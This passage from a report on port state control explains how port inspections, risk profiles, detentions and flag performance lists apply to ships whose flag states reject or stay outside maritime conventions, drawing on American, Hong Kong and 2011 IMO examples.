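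Governments often avoid the problem by defining the offence so that it happens in port. For example, they can punish a ship for presenting a false oil record book on arrival, rather than for the discharge the book conceals. Australia went further in the Torres Strait, an international waterway where foreign ships have a right of passage. After other governments objected to compulsory pilots there, Australia limited enforcement to ships that enter its ports. The offence is entering an Australian port after passing through the strait without a pilot, even on an earlier voyage. The United States accepted this as a condition of port entry. Singapore had argued in 2006 that the threat of prosecution at a later port call still impaired the right of passage.

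In 2011 the EU's Court of Justice upheld a scheme that required airlines using EU airports to surrender emission allowances for whole flights, including the parts outside European airspace. The court took a broad view of territory, reasoning that the aircraft were physically present in the EU and the airlines had chosen to fly there. Several governments had protested, and many legal scholars thought the court had played down the scheme's effects abroad.

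Kopela would defend such measures more openly, arguing that damage to the oceans and the atmosphere concerns every state and so gives a port state sufficient reason to act. The port state should first try to negotiate an international rule, keep its measure proportionate and consider the flag state's interests. Enforcing an international standard is easier to defend than enforcing a national one, because the international standard reflects a broad consensus even if some states disagree. Kopela also draws on Cedric Ryngaert's suggestion that the state most closely linked to a problem may lose the right to protest if it fails to deal with the problem.

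*Extraterritorial State Action in the Global Interest* likewise supports well-meant unilateral action, arguing that doing nothing may be worse. *Extraterritoriality's Empire* argues against such laws in general, comparing them to colonial rule because great powers use them to govern foreigners abroad. This criticism applies more to a rule that one government wrote alone than to a MARPOL amendment that two thirds of the voting parties adopted. Cameroon could still object that a majority of other states cannot consent on its behalf.

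### Limits on what a port state may demand

A port state must not discriminate between flags, and UNCLOS requires it to act in good faith and not abuse its rights. The Netherlands could not demand more of Liberian ships than of Greek ones in the same position merely to punish Liberia for its objection. UNCLOS also forbids port states from delaying a ship longer than a pollution investigation requires.

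Ryngaert and Ringbom expect the most effective limits to come from trade law, because governments can bring complaints to the World Trade Organization (WTO). Article V of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) guarantees freedom of transit for goods crossing one member's territory on the way to or from another's, and forbids distinctions based on a ship's flag. If the Netherlands turned away a ship carrying containers for Switzerland, it could face a complaint under Article V. The GATT's restrictions on import bans might also apply.

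Article XX allows exceptions for measures that protect health or conserve natural resources, provided that they are not arbitrary or disguised protection for local industry. Ryngaert and Ringbom report that Robin Churchill and Andrew Serdy think many port measures would qualify, especially if they carried out an international agreement or followed a failed attempt to reach one. The closest WTO precedent concerned an American ban on shrimp caught in ways that killed sea turtles. The WTO's Appellate Body found a sufficient link between the United States and the turtles, which also migrated through American waters, but declined to decide whether Article XX has a general territorial limit. Two disputes over fishing boats' access to ports reached the WTO, but the parties settled both.

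The *Sea Watch* judgment of August 2022 limits what port states in the EU can demand of a ship with valid certificates. Sea Watch, a German charity, used ships that Germany had certified as cargo vessels to rescue migrants in the Mediterranean. Italian authorities inspected and detained two of them, partly because the ships lacked certification for rescue work and had carried more people than their certificates allowed. According to Courthouse News, Sea Watch said Italy was demanding a certificate that Germany did not offer.

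The Court of Justice of the European Union held that the EU's port inspection directive applied to Sea Watch's rescue ships. Italy could order an extra inspection only if it had serious indications of a danger to health, safety, working conditions or the environment, and it had to give detailed reasons. The EU Migration Law Blog's *Sea Watch cases before the EU Court of Justice* explains that the ships' classification as cargo vessels and the number of people they had rescued were not enough on their own. Italy could not require certificates other than those issued by the flag state, or compliance with all the rules for another class of ship. Chambers' *Ships carrying out search and rescue activities are not subject to detention* adds that inspectors could detain a ship only if its deficiencies posed a clear threat to safety, health or the environment.

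This may not protect the Liberian bulk carrier, whose flag state does not issue documents under the amendment it rejected. Germany and Italy were both bound by the conventions in question, and Italy was trying to replace Germany's classification of the ships with its own, whereas Liberia's certificates do not cover the amended rule at all. The inspection directive also has separate provisions for ships whose flag states are not party to a convention. Kopela notes that these provisions require substantial compliance with the convention before the ship sails. Dutch inspectors would be safer checking whether the ship itself meets the rule than insisting on a Liberian document that doesn't exist. It is less certain whether missing energy efficiency papers alone could be a clear enough threat to justify detention.

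### What is settled and what is disputed

There is broad agreement that a port state can refuse entry to a foreign ship that is neither in distress nor protected by a treaty right. If the port state has accepted an IMO rule, it can also apply that rule to the condition of any ship in its port, whatever the flag. The third-state rule does not prevent this, because the flag state acquires no duty.

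Lawyers still disagree about how far a port state can punish conduct on the high seas, or detain or fine ships for breaking its own equipment rules when those exceed international standards. Treaties are unlikely to settle these questions soon, so the answers will depend largely on which measures other governments tolerate. Marten, in a passage that Kopela quotes, expects the wider view of port state powers to become more accepted if enforcement is unobtrusive enough to avoid international protest.

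## What happens to such a ship in port?

Dutch inspectors have a risk grade for the Liberian bulk carrier before it reaches Rotterdam. The grade largely determines how soon they will board, and it doesn't depend on which amendments Liberia has rejected. The rejection starts to matter on board, when an inspector looks for a certificate that Liberia doesn't issue.

### How inspectors choose a ship

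The grade comes from THETIS, a database that EMSA hosts for the Paris MoU. According to the Paris MoU's *Ship Risk Profile*, the system regrades every ship each night as high, standard or low risk. It uses the ship's type, age and flag, the records of the classification society that certified it and the company that manages it, and the ship's own inspections over the past 36 months. A bad inspection of one ship can therefore change the grades of the company's other ships by the next morning.

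Under the European Union's *Design of Ship Risk Profile* (2009), a ship is high-risk once it has five points. Bulk carriers, passenger ships and tankers for oil, gas or chemicals get two points for their type, and any ship more than 12 years old gets one. A flag on the Black List, the worst of the three grades for flags, adds one or two. A poorly performing management company adds two. A poorly performing classification society adds one, as do two or more past detentions.

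Suppose the bulk carrier is 15 years old and has a clean record. Under Liberia's flag it has three points and is a standard-risk ship. If the owner moved it to the Comoros register, it would have five points and be high-risk, even with the same hull, crew and management.

A high-risk ship is due for inspection six months after its last one, a standard-risk ship after twelve and a low-risk ship after thirty-six. The Paris MoU calls ships that are due "Priority I", and each authority has agreed to inspect every one that calls at its ports. Inspectors can also board earlier if, for example, the ship has had a collision or another authority has reported a problem. High-risk ships get an expanded inspection, which covers a fixed list of areas. Tankers, bulk carriers and passenger ships more than 12 years old also get one, so the 15-year-old ship would get expanded inspections under either flag,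 but twice as often under the flag of Comoros.

These inspections mainly cover merchant ships. In British ports, for instance, warships, fishing vessels and pleasure craft are exempt under *MGN 711 (M) The Merchant Shipping (Port State Control) Regulations 2026*.

At first, Liberia's objection would not lead to earlier inspections of its ships. It could later, because deficiencies under the rejected rule go on a ship's record, and a ship needs a good record to qualify as low-risk. Members also plan to add new environmental criteria to the risk profile from July 2027, which would give environmental performance more weight (Paris MoU, 2026).

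### Documents first, then the ship

A younger ship normally gets a lighter inspection at first. The inspector checks the documents and goes no further without the "clear grounds" described earlier. These could include an expired certificate, missing equipment, a badly corroded hull or, under the IMO's guidance, a master or crew who don't know essential procedures. If there are clear grounds, the inspector makes a more detailed inspection, which can include testing equipment and watching the crew carry out a drill.

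This sequence comes from the IMO's Procedures for Port State Control, which regional regimes widely follow even though they are not mandatory, according to MaritimeCyprus' *IMO* (2026). The edition that took effect in January 2026 kept the sequence but gave inspectors more reason to look beyond the documents. The Bahamas Maritime Authority warned owners that inspectors would be less tolerant of "paper compliance". A crew's inability to operate its pollution equipment may now help justify a detention even if every certificate is in order.

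### When there is no certificate to check

Section 1.5 of the IMO's Procedures covers ships that lack a certificate because their flag state is not a party. Parties should apply the same procedures to these ships, so that they undergo equivalent surveys and inspections. The inspector has to be satisfied that the ship and crew pose no danger to people on board and no unreasonable threat to the marine environment.

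The inspector may consider other documents, even if they aren't in the form the convention requires. The ship's condition should be compatible with the convention's aims. If it isn't, the port state should impose whatever restrictions are needed to reach a comparable level of safety and environmental protection.

How easily an inspector can make this judgement depends on the rule. For a limit on sulphur in fuel, the inspector can send a sample from the tank to a laboratory. For a ballast water treatment system, the inspector can ask the crew to run it. The energy efficiency index (EEXI) is much harder to check because it is calculated from the ship's engine power, speed and capacity rather than measured directly. The owner of a Liberian ship could pay a classification society to do the calculation anyway, and section 1.5 would let the inspector rely on the result. In that case, the owner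 would not need an official certificate, because of Liberia's objection, but would still have to show that the ship complies.

EU law is stricter about inspections. Since a 2013 amendment, Article 3(3) of Directive 2009/16/EC on port state control has required a more detailed inspection of any ship whose flag state is not party to a convention. The inspector needs no clear grounds and cannot stop at a quick check of the ship's papers. The rule fits Cameroon, which never joined the protocol that contains Annex VI, better than it fits Liberia in the example, which rejected only one amendment. A Dutch inspector who found no EEXI documents on the Liberian ship could probably justify a more detailed inspection on clear grounds anyway.

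Directive (EU) 2024/3099, which member states must apply from July 2027, widens the set of conventions that inspectors enforce. One addition is the Hong Kong Convention on ship recycling, which entered into force in June 2025, sixteen years after its adoption. The directive's preamble, in the Council of the EU's text, also says the European Commission should be able to add a convention to the EU's list without a full revision of the directive, once the convention has entered into force and the Paris MoU has adopted it as a relevant instrument. This would shorten the time before ships from a state that stays out of a future convention had to meet its rules in EU ports.

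### Deficiencies, detention and release

Inspectors record each fault as a deficiency and set a deadline for fixing it, which may be before departure, at the next port or within a certain number of days. Most faults don't stop a ship from sailing. In 2025, Paris MoU inspectors found deficiencies in 9,879 inspections and detained the ship in 688 of them, according to the MoU's annual report.

An inspector deciding whether to detain a ship considers whether it can safely make its next voyage. Among other things, it must be able to navigate, handle its cargo, fight a fire and avoid polluting the sea. Under the Paris MoU's *Guidelines on detention and action taken* (2026), failing any one of these tests makes detention a strong possibility, and several less serious deficiencies together may also justify it. The guidelines list examples of grounds for detention under each convention, but inspectors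 may also act on other serious faults. Under the STCW convention on seafarers' training, however, the listed deficiencies are the only grounds for detention.

This discretion lets inspectors deal with ships that no checklist anticipated, but it also makes abuse harder to prove. For example, InterManager's *IMO Council 137th Session* (2026) reports a complaint that one member of the Tokyo MoU suddenly began detaining far more Panama-flagged ships during an unrelated trade dispute. A later section examines this case.

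A detained ship normally stays until the crew or a contractor has fixed the serious deficiencies. If the port has no suitable yard, the ship may sail to one elsewhere under the rules in the Paris MoU's *Refusal of Access (Banning) Procedure and Notification Checklist* (2020). The yard should normally be able to start work within seven days of the ship's arrival. The company must show that it has a repair contract. The ship generally sails without cargo. The flag state, or a classification society acting for it, must confirm that the ship may make the voyage, and must either endorse its certificates or issue temporary ones. The port state can add its own conditions.

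### Refusal of access

A detention delays one voyage, whereas refusal of access closes every port in the Paris MoU region to the ship, apart from those of its own flag state. The Paris MoU's *Banning* lists three reasons for such a ban:

- Inspectors have detained the ship three times within 36 months, if its flag is on the Black List, or within 24 months, if its flag is on the Grey List.
- The ship has sailed in defiance of a detention order.
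- The ship has failed to call at the agreed repair yard.

Ships under White List flags are exempt from the ban for repeated detentions. For other ships, the ban starts as soon as the ship leaves port after its third detention, according to the European Union's *Provisions concerning refusal of access to ports and anchorages within the Community*. The flag at the time of that detention counts, so an owner can't escape the ban by moving the ship to a better flag afterwards. A banned ship may still enter a port in an emergency, to reduce a risk of pollution, or to have its faults repaired.

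Under the Paris MoU, a first ban lasts at least 3 months, a second at least 12 months and a third at least 24 months. After a third ban, a ship can return only if it has a White List flag, a high-performing management company and certificates from an organisation that at least one member recognises. Otherwise the ban is permanent. Any detention after a third ban also leads to a permanent ban.

To get a ban lifted, the owner must produce a statement from the flag state's administration that the ship conforms to all applicable international conventions. A statement from a classification society isn't accepted instead. Cameroon, for example, might sincerely regard Annex VI as inapplicable to its ships and sign the statement even if the ship doesn't comply with that annex. But the ship must then pass a new inspection at the company's expense, and the authority that imposed the ban decides whether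 the result is good enough.

Bans are rare. Paris MoU members imposed 19 in 2025, up from 15 in 2024 and 11 in 2023. Of the 45 bans in those three years, 33 were for repeated detentions, 11 for failing to call at a repair yard, and one for leaving while under detention. Ships from eight flags now on the Black List received 34 of the bans. Two Liberian ships were also banned, both for failing to call at a repair yard.

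### How one detention affects other ships under the flag

The Paris MoU publishes its White, Grey and Black Lists every year, based on inspections from the previous three calendar years. It leaves out flags with fewer than 30 inspections. For the rest, it compares the number of detentions with the number expected if inspectors detained 7% of the flag's ships, allowing a margin for chance.

If *N* is the number of inspections and *p* is 0.07, the two limits are:

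- Black to Grey: *Np* + 0.5 + 1.645 × √(*Np*(1 − *p*))
- Grey to White: *Np* − 0.5 − 1.645 × √(*Np*(1 − *p*))

A flag with more detentions than the first limit goes on the Black List, and one with fewer than the second goes on the White List. The figure 1.645 sets the margin at 95% statistical confidence.

Inspectors detained Comoros-flagged ships 59 times in 254 inspections from 2023 to 2025. At a detention rate of 7%, the expected number is 17.8. Adding 0.5 and a margin for chance of 6.7 gives 25, and the Black List begins above that number. Comoros would have needed 10 or fewer detentions to reach the White List.

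The same formula measures how bad a Black List flag is. The Paris MoU raises the 7% yardstick in steps of three percentage points and recalculates the limit, adding one to the flag's "excess factor" at each step. With a yardstick of 16%, the limit for Comoros is about 51 detentions, well below its 59. At 19% the limit is just over 59, so its excess factor is 4.99, just short of 5. Any flag at 4 or above counts as very high risk, which adds two points to the risk profile of each of its ships.

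The detentions of badly run ships under the flag of Comoros therefore also count against a well-run one. It can't be classed as low-risk, it may face inspections twice as often, and three detentions within three years will get it banned from the region. Its owner can avoid this by moving the ship to a better flag before it gets into trouble, and the registry then loses income. The lists thus put pressure on flag states without any action against the states themselves.

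The 7% yardstick is generous, since the actual detention rate in 2025 was 4.18%. Liberia and Panama are on the White List even though their rates were higher than that, at 4.7% and 5.4%. Flags with few inspections also get the benefit of the doubt. Tunisia is on the Grey List with 5 detentions in 31 inspections (16%), while Saint Kitts and Nevis is on the Black List with a rate of 11%, because bad luck is a much less likely explanation over 372 inspections.

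Even so, the formula gives a large registry a reason to care about a rule it has rejected, since a detention under that rule counts as much as one for a broken lifeboat. Panama had 338 detentions from 2023 to 2025 and needed fewer than 369 to be on the White List. Its ships undergo about 1,900 inspections a year. If Panama rejected an amendment and inspectors detained eleven more of its ships a year as a result, it would fall to the Grey List. None of its ships could then be rated low-risk, including those that complied with the amendment. Liberia has more room, with 276 detentions and a limit of 408.

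The Paris MoU plans to introduce a new formula in July 2027, and the Tokyo MOU will adopt a harmonised one in January 2028.

### The scale of inspection in 2025

| | Paris MoU | Tokyo MoU |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections | 16,474 | 35,546 |
| Inspections that found deficiencies | 9,879 (60%) | 23,230 (65%) |
| Deficiencies | 51,797 | 90,168 |
| Detentions | 688 | 1,255 |
| Detention rate, 2025 | 4.18% | 3.53% |
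| Detention rate, 2024 | 4.03% | 3.71% |
| Detention rate, 2019 | 2.99% | 3.13% |

The Tokyo MOU inspections covered 19,980 different ships, about two-thirds of those that visited the region. High-risk ships accounted for 41% of inspections and low-risk ships for 13%. The smaller Black Sea regime made 5,117 inspections, 11.6% more than in 2024, according to the Black Sea MoU's *Annual Report for 2025*.

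A detention rate depends on which ships inspectors choose and how strict they are, as well as on the condition of the ships, so the Paris MoU's higher rate does not necessarily mean that worse ships visit Europe. The mix of ship types also differs, but this doesn't seem to explain the gap. General cargo ships have the highest detention rate of any common type in the Paris MoU, at 6.8%, and make up a larger share of inspections there than in the Tokyo MoU. But bulk carriers, which have a 5.4% detention rate in the Paris MoU, make up a much larger share in the Tokyo MoU. Applying the Paris MoU's detention rates to the Tokyo MoU's mix of general cargo ships, bulk carriers and other ships gives about 4.3%, slightly above the Paris MoU's actual rate.

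Detention rates can also differ by region for ships under the same flag. Inspectors detained Panamanian ships in 5.4% of inspections in the Paris MoU and 4.5% in the Tokyo MoU. Panama's ships in Europe may be older or less well maintained than those in Asia, or European inspectors may be stricter. The published totals can't distinguish between these explanations or show why the rate has been rising in the Paris MoU and falling in the Tokyo MoU. The Paris MoU found no particular type of deficiency behind its increase.

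For a state thinking of rejecting a rule, the overall detention rate matters less than how often inspectors check that rule. Fire safety accounted for 17% of deficiencies in the Paris MoU in 2025, and MARPOL's Annex VI for 1.9%. But inspectors' attention can shift quickly. From September to November 2025, the Paris and Tokyo MoUs ran a joint campaign in which inspectors worked through an extra set of questions on ballast water. Ballast water deficiencies for the year rose by 65% in the Paris MoU and tripled in the Tokyo MoU, where 30 ships were detained as a direct result of the campaign.

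## Have ships of states outside a rule complied with it in practice?

The best evidence comes from ships whose flag states never joined a convention. The United States has not joined the Maritime Labour Convention or the ballast water convention, but its Coast Guard has set up programmes to help American ships prove that they meet both. There is far less evidence about states that join a convention and then reject an amendment, as Liberia does in the running example.

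### American ships and the labour convention

The Maritime Labour Convention sets minimum standards for seafarers' working conditions, including hours of rest, accommodation, food and medical care. American officials published guidance for shipowners three weeks before the convention took effect on 20 August 2013. The United States had not ratified it, so the US Coast Guard could not enforce it on American ships or on foreign ships in American waters, according to the updated guidance, *CH-1 to Guidance Implementing the Maritime Labour Convention, 2006* (2017). But ratifying governments had to apply the convention to every ship in their ports, so an American ship that couldn't show that it complied might be detained abroad.

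An owner who wants to reduce that risk can ask for a statement of voluntary compliance. A classification society normally inspects the ship and issues the statement, which covers fourteen subjects, including the crew's minimum age, wages and onboard complaint procedures. The owner must also write down how the ship will meet the standards between inspections. The Coast Guard modelled the form on the convention's own certificate, so it will be familiar to foreign inspectors.

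The statement certifies compliance with American laws and other measures that the Coast Guard considers to be in line with the convention. Ratifying governments also have some flexibility, because the convention lets them rely on collective agreements, established industry practice or "substantially equivalent" national measures. But parties must treat each other's certificates as prima facie evidence, meaning proof that stands unless something contradicts it, and they have no such duty towards the American statement. The Coast Guard advises owners to be ready to show inspectors what they have actually done.

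Two exchanges in the US Coast Guard's *Frequently Asked Questions* show the disadvantage. One operator asked about sleeping quarters on offshore supply vessels, which carry equipment and workers to oil platforms. The convention is more flexible about accommodation on certain special-purpose ships, and the Coast Guard had decided that these vessels could qualify. But it told the operator that it could not issue a ruling binding on foreign inspectors, because the United States was not a party to the convention.

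The other question came from an owner planning a single international voyage without a statement. The United States did not issue the two-year medical certificates that seafarers are expected to have under the convention. The Coast Guard pointed to a transitional period that ran until January 2017 and said the owner could have the crew examined under international guidelines. An American crew might therefore take a medical examination designed around a convention that the United States had not joined.

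The 2014 amendments to the convention required shipowners to have financial security to pay for sending seafarers home and for claims over injury or death, and to carry evidence of it on board. In September 2017 the Coast Guard revised its forms to cover these requirements and added a standard letter that could serve as the evidence. The United States had accepted neither the convention nor the amendments, so this example shows that the paperwork for non-party ships can be updated as a treaty changes.

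American ships have to comply with the convention only if they visit countries that have ratified it, and the Coast Guard told its local officers to concentrate on ships that visit those countries regularly. The convention does not cover ships that stay on American inland waters.

### Ballast water, where paperwork may not be enough

The ballast water convention took effect on 8 September 2017. Two days earlier, the Coast Guard established a similar voluntary programme in a policy letter by Edwards (2017), *Guidelines for Voluntary Compliance with the International Convention*. Here the statement certifies that a ship meets the convention's own requirements. To get one, a ship must:

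- pass a survey in accordance with the convention;
- have an approved plan for managing its ballast water;
- keep a ballast water record book in the required form;
- follow the convention's timetable for moving to stricter standards;
- use one of its accepted methods, either exchanging ballast water at sea or meeting a limit on living organisms in the water it discharges.

American ballast water rules were already similar to the convention, but they did not cover everything on this list. For example, they required a ship to have a plan but did not require the Coast Guard to approve it. An owner could close that gap with a document review.

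A gap in equipment approval could cost more. Some treatment systems kill organisms with chemicals, which the IMO evaluates separately under the convention. In the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency regulates those chemicals under its own rules. Edwards warned that foreign ports might therefore not accept a chemical system that only the Coast Guard had approved. An American owner who planned to trade abroad had a reason to buy an IMO-approved system from the start.

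According to the letter, the statement is "persuasive evidence", but no party has to treat it as conclusive. A foreign inspector can still examine the record book or sample the ballast water. If the sample shows a problem, the port state can stop the ship from discharging until it can do so safely.

The United States stayed out of the convention and continued to apply its own law in its ports. According to The Maritime Executive's *US Clarifies Ballast Water Convention Stance*, the Coast Guard would not check ships in American waters against the convention but would hold them to American ballast water requirements. Ships trading between Houston and Rotterdam, including American ones, therefore have to meet American rules in Houston and the convention's rules in Rotterdam.

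The parties have already shown they can change those rules without waiting for the United States. By the time enough states had ratified the convention, its original timetable was out of date. In July 2017, IMO members drafted a new one, and a resolution recommended that parties apply it as soon as the convention took effect, before the formal amendment was in force. The Coast Guard attached the draft to its letter so that American owners would know what to expect.

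Later amendments would affect American ships in the same way. Three of the five conditions for an American statement refer to particular regulations in the convention's annex. If the parties rewrote those regulations, the Coast Guard would probably have to revise the conditions, as it revised its forms after the labour amendments. As a non-party, the United States could not lodge an objection to the changes and would have no obligation to accept them, but the parties would apply them to American ships in their ports.

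Ships under other non-party flags face the same demand for substitute documents. Since June 2025, parties to the Hong Kong Convention on ship recycling have required ships to carry an inventory of hazardous materials. Maritime Mutual's *Hong Kong Ship Recycling Convention*, an insurer's bulletin for shipowners, advises that ships over 500 gross tons under non-party flags need a statement of compliance when they enter a party's jurisdiction. This statement differs from the document that ships under party flags carry more in name than in content.

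### How much the American case proves

The Coast Guard's guidance shows what the agency expected foreign inspectors to do and how it thought owners should respond. It doesn't show how many ships obtained statements, how many changed their equipment or working practices, or how often foreign ports detained American ships that had no proof of compliance.

The two programmes are also an easy test of port state control. American law already covered much of what the labour convention required, and the Coast Guard considered the two ballast water regimes generally aligned. To comply, many owners would have needed only an additional survey and some documents. A state that stayed out because it opposed the substance of a rule would be a harder test, since its shipowners might have to buy equipment or change how their ships operated.

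There is some evidence that owners expected to comply even with rules they disliked. Before the ballast water convention took effect, Dick Welsh, the director of the Isle of Man Ship Registry, said in SuperyachtNews' *No more favourable treatment* that nobody wanted it because the equipment would be very expensive to fit, but that ships from countries outside it would still have to comply. Welsh had no obvious reason to exaggerate the convention's reach, since the registry's customers would bear those costs. But this was a prediction about inspections that had not yet begun.

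### Hong Kong's calculation in 1992

Governments rarely publish their reasons for deciding that staying outside a rule isn't worth it. One exception comes from Hong Kong, then a British territory. In 1985 Britain had extended MARPOL's annexes on oil and bulk chemicals to Hong Kong, but not the optional Annex III, on harmful substances in packages. Annex III was due to take effect internationally on 1 July 1992, and Hong Kong had to decide whether to accept it.

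Officials set out the choice on 28 April in a confidential memorandum, the Hong Kong Executive Council's *Annex III to the International Convention for the Prevention of Pollution* (1992). They began with the no-more-favourable-treatment clause, telling the Council that if Hong Kong stayed out, its ships could not claim any privileges under the annex and ports that had accepted it could inspect them unilaterally. Ships carrying harmful substances would be particularly exposed.

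The ports in question belonged to "virtually all of our principal maritime trading partners", so staying out of the annex could cause delays abroad, at significant financial cost to shipowners. Officials also feared damage to Hong Kong's reputation and to its ship register. The policy for the register was to follow all relevant maritime conventions that benefited Hong Kong. They advised the Hong Kong Executive Council that there was in practice "no advantage to be gained" from refusing the annex.

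To accept it, Hong Kong would need new regulations requiring local manufacturers and shippers to pack, label and document harmful substances in the prescribed way. Its Marine Department would also have to carry out extra inspections, which officials expected to add only minor costs. Harkin (1992), in *Hong Kong*, a British Foreign Office minute, reported that the council had approved the plan by 4 June, subject to consultation with China.

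The memorandum was confidential advice from within the government, which makes it more useful evidence than a public speech in favour of environmental protection. It gave foreign inspections as a commercial reason to accept the rule. But it was written to support a recommendation, and it predicted delays without citing any that had already occurred. Hong Kong was also unusually sensitive to the threat because it depended on shipping and promoted its register as reputable.

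China, by contrast, had joined MARPOL but by 1992 had accepted only the two compulsory annexes. The same clause applied to its ships, so the prospect of foreign inspections had not been enough to make China accept Annex III. Port state control can make a government's refusal less valuable to shipowners without persuading the government to accept the rule.

### The 2011 dispute over equal treatment

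In the American and Hong Kong cases, nobody seriously disputed that ports should treat all flags alike, but several large developing countries did in 2011, when the IMO's environment committee considered energy efficiency rules for ships. The proposed rules, a new chapter of MARPOL's Annex VI, would set a minimum design efficiency for new ships and require ships to carry an energy management plan.

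The opponents relied on the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities" from the UN's 1992 climate convention, which holds that all states share responsibility for climate change but developed countries should do more. The 1997 Kyoto Protocol applied it by setting binding emission targets only for industrialised countries. In a statement recorded in the IMO's *Report of the Marine Environment Protection Committee on its Sixty-Second Session* (2011), India argued that governments could not use the no-more-favourable-treatment clause to avoid this distinction. If a ship from a developing country had to meet the same standard as one from Europe, the shipping rules would in effect cancel a concession that developing countries had won in the climate negotiations.

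Australia replied that the principle belonged to another international body, and that the IMO's own principle was to apply universal rules to all ships without discrimination. It also argued that exempting some flags would defeat the purpose of the rules, because owners could move their ships to an exempt flag. If Liberian ships were exempt because Liberia is a developing country, the main beneficiaries could include Greek owners with ships on the Liberian register.

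India's complaint about fairness was more convincing than the exemption it proposed. A poor country may have good reason to ask for help with the cost of cleaner ships, but much of the benefit of exempting its flag would go to foreign owners. Financial support or access to technology could be targeted more precisely. Brazil, China and Saudi Arabia all complained that the package lacked adequate commitments on technology transfer.

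The opponents had other objections. China considered the efficiency formula immature, with unresolved questions about the baseline, the ship types covered and how to verify the results. Saudi Arabia argued that greenhouse gases were not pollutants and so fell outside MARPOL's purpose. Brazil objected that the committee had never before approved and adopted MARPOL amendments at a single session. Chile wanted more time, but said its own fleet had already adopted strict efficiency measures, partly because it needed to compete in distant markets.

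The parties to Annex VI adopted the amendments on 15 July 2011. IISD (2011), a research institute that reports on environmental negotiations, called them the first mandatory global regime for cutting greenhouse gases in an international industry. According to Transport & Environment, a European environmental group, 49 countries voted in favour, five voted against and two abstained. EDF, an American environmental group, counted 48 in favour. Either total was far above the required two-thirds majority. India opposed the rules but had no vote because it had not yet joined Annex VI.

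Before the vote, negotiators had agreed, as a concession, to let flag states grant waivers delaying the design standard for new ships. The waivers were not limited to ships built in developing countries. Transport & Environment (2011) warned that they might last long enough for owners to bypass the whole first phase, which required a 10% improvement for ships built from 2015 to 2019. The Clean Shipping Coalition, an observer at the meeting, feared a rush to register new ships with flag states willing to grant waivers.

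A government that disliked the design standard could postpone it for its ships without rejecting the amendment. A foreign inspector would have had little basis to object, because a ship with a valid waiver was following the amended rules. Allowing waivers kept the opposing governments in a common system, but it also removed much of the conflict that would have tested port state control.

### What happened to the opponents' ships?

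After the vote, China announced a reservation and said it was in no position to accept the amendments. Brazil and Venezuela also reserved their positions. Such statements to a committee do not necessarily count as opt-outs under MARPOL. A government that voted against an amendment is still bound by it unless it notifies the IMO in writing.

The opponents could not have stopped the amendments by voting no. Five objections would also have been too few to block them by number, because at least 55 parties took part in the vote and at least 19 would have had to object. Opponents could still opt out individually, but there is no clear sign that any did. The Dutch Treaty Database lists reservations or declarations to the Annex VI protocol from Costa Rica, Denmark, New Zealand and the United States, but none from the five governments that criticised the amendments after the vote. This isn't conclusive,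 because the list may leave out objections to individual amendments.

Hong Kong provides limited evidence of what happened later. Annex VI has applied there since March 2008, through an extension by China. In a notice about new requirements under the annex, the Hong Kong Marine Department (2025) told owners that all Hong Kong-registered ships must comply with Annex VI where it applies, and that port states could intervene if they did not. China's opposition in 2011 has therefore not given Hong Kong-registered ships a general exemption. However, Hong Kong runs its register separately from the mainland's, and the notice does not cover how mainland Chinese, Brazilian or Saudi ships fared in foreign ports.

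### The missing evidence on formal objections

There appears to be no published record of inspectors enforcing an amendment against a ship whose flag state was a party to the convention but had formally rejected that amendment, or of inspectors exempting such a ship because of the objection. The claim that an objection gives a ship little protection in foreign ports therefore rests on the treaty texts and on the experience of non-parties.

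Such cases could have occurred without being visible in the records. The regional MoUs publish detentions by flag and deficiencies by subject, but neither figure shows whether the flag state had accepted the rule in question. If an owner complied in advance and carried proof from a classification society, the inspector would have had nothing to record. Costa Rica's reservation could eventually produce a case, but it is recent and affects few ships.

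The comparison between objectors and non-parties is reasonably strong for MARPOL, which expressly treats a state that objects to an amendment as a non-party for that amendment. Compliance may even be easier for an objector's ships, because they already undergo surveys under the rest of the convention and need evidence on only one more point. But an objector, unlike a non-party, can still use MARPOL's provisions on arbitration and compensation, so a port state might hesitate to detain one of its ships over a disputed amendment. The comparison is weaker for SOLAS, which does not treat an objector as a non-party.

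The silence has at least three possible explanations. Governments may see little point in objecting because their ships would have to comply abroad anyway, as Hong Kong's officials reasoned about Annex III. They may get the concessions they need before a rule takes effect, as with the waivers of 2011. Or port states may quietly avoid confronting a flag state that has objected. The first would mean that port state control works mainly by deterrence, while the third would mean that nobody has seriously tested it against an objector. To tell the explanations apart, researchers would need inspection records for ships whose flag state had formally rejected a costly amendment, and evidence of what the owners did before those ships reached port.

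## Does port inspection make ships safer, and how do owners avoid it?

Port inspections seem to get faults repaired, but it is much less certain that they prevent accidents. This is partly because inspectors choose to board the ships they consider most dangerous, and partly because many accidents depend on what a crew does at sea. Owners can avoid inspections by changing a ship's flag or sending it to ports where inspectors are less strict. Some tankers that carry sanctioned oil stay away from strict ports altogether.

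### Why inspected ships can look more dangerous

Knapp and Franses (2006), in *Analysis of the Maritime Inspection Regimes*, examined how the probability of a casualty, the industry's term for a serious accident, varied with how often ships were inspected and detained. They concluded that very frequent inspection does not necessarily lower that probability and can raise it.

If heavily inspected ships are wrecked more often, the likely reason is that inspectors board high-risk ships more often, since inspections themselves are unlikely to cause wrecks. Even if inspections prevented many accidents among these ships, the ships could still have more accidents than the rest of the fleet.

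Cariou, Mejia and Wolff (2008), in *On the effectiveness of port state control inspections*, compared ships with their own earlier records, so permanent differences between good and bad ships can't explain their results. They analysed 4,080 observations from Swedish inspections between 1996 and 2001, including 874 repeat inspections. The number of deficiencies fell by 63% from one inspection to the next, which would take a ship with eight deficiencies down to about three.

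Luck may explain some of the 63% figure. A ship's result depends partly on how thorough the inspector is and on what happens to break that week. Ships that do unusually badly at one inspection will on average do better at the next, even if their owners change nothing, and inspectors are especially likely to return to those ships. The figure also covers only ships that came back, so it leaves out any that owners kept away from Sweden after a bad inspection. The true effect is probably smaller than 63%, but it would be surprising if there were none, since inspectors order owners to fix the faults and can hold the ship until they do.

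Even repeated detention does not deter some owners from running substandard ships. In 2025, 52 ships appeared on the Tokyo MoU's monthly lists of under-performing ships, which cover ships detained three or more times in the previous twelve months. Most detained ships are detained only once, however, according to a paper by Survitec, a safety equipment supplier, summarised in The Maritime Executive's *Preventable PSC Detentions are Increasing Across the Fleet* (2026).

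### From fewer deficiencies to fewer accidents?

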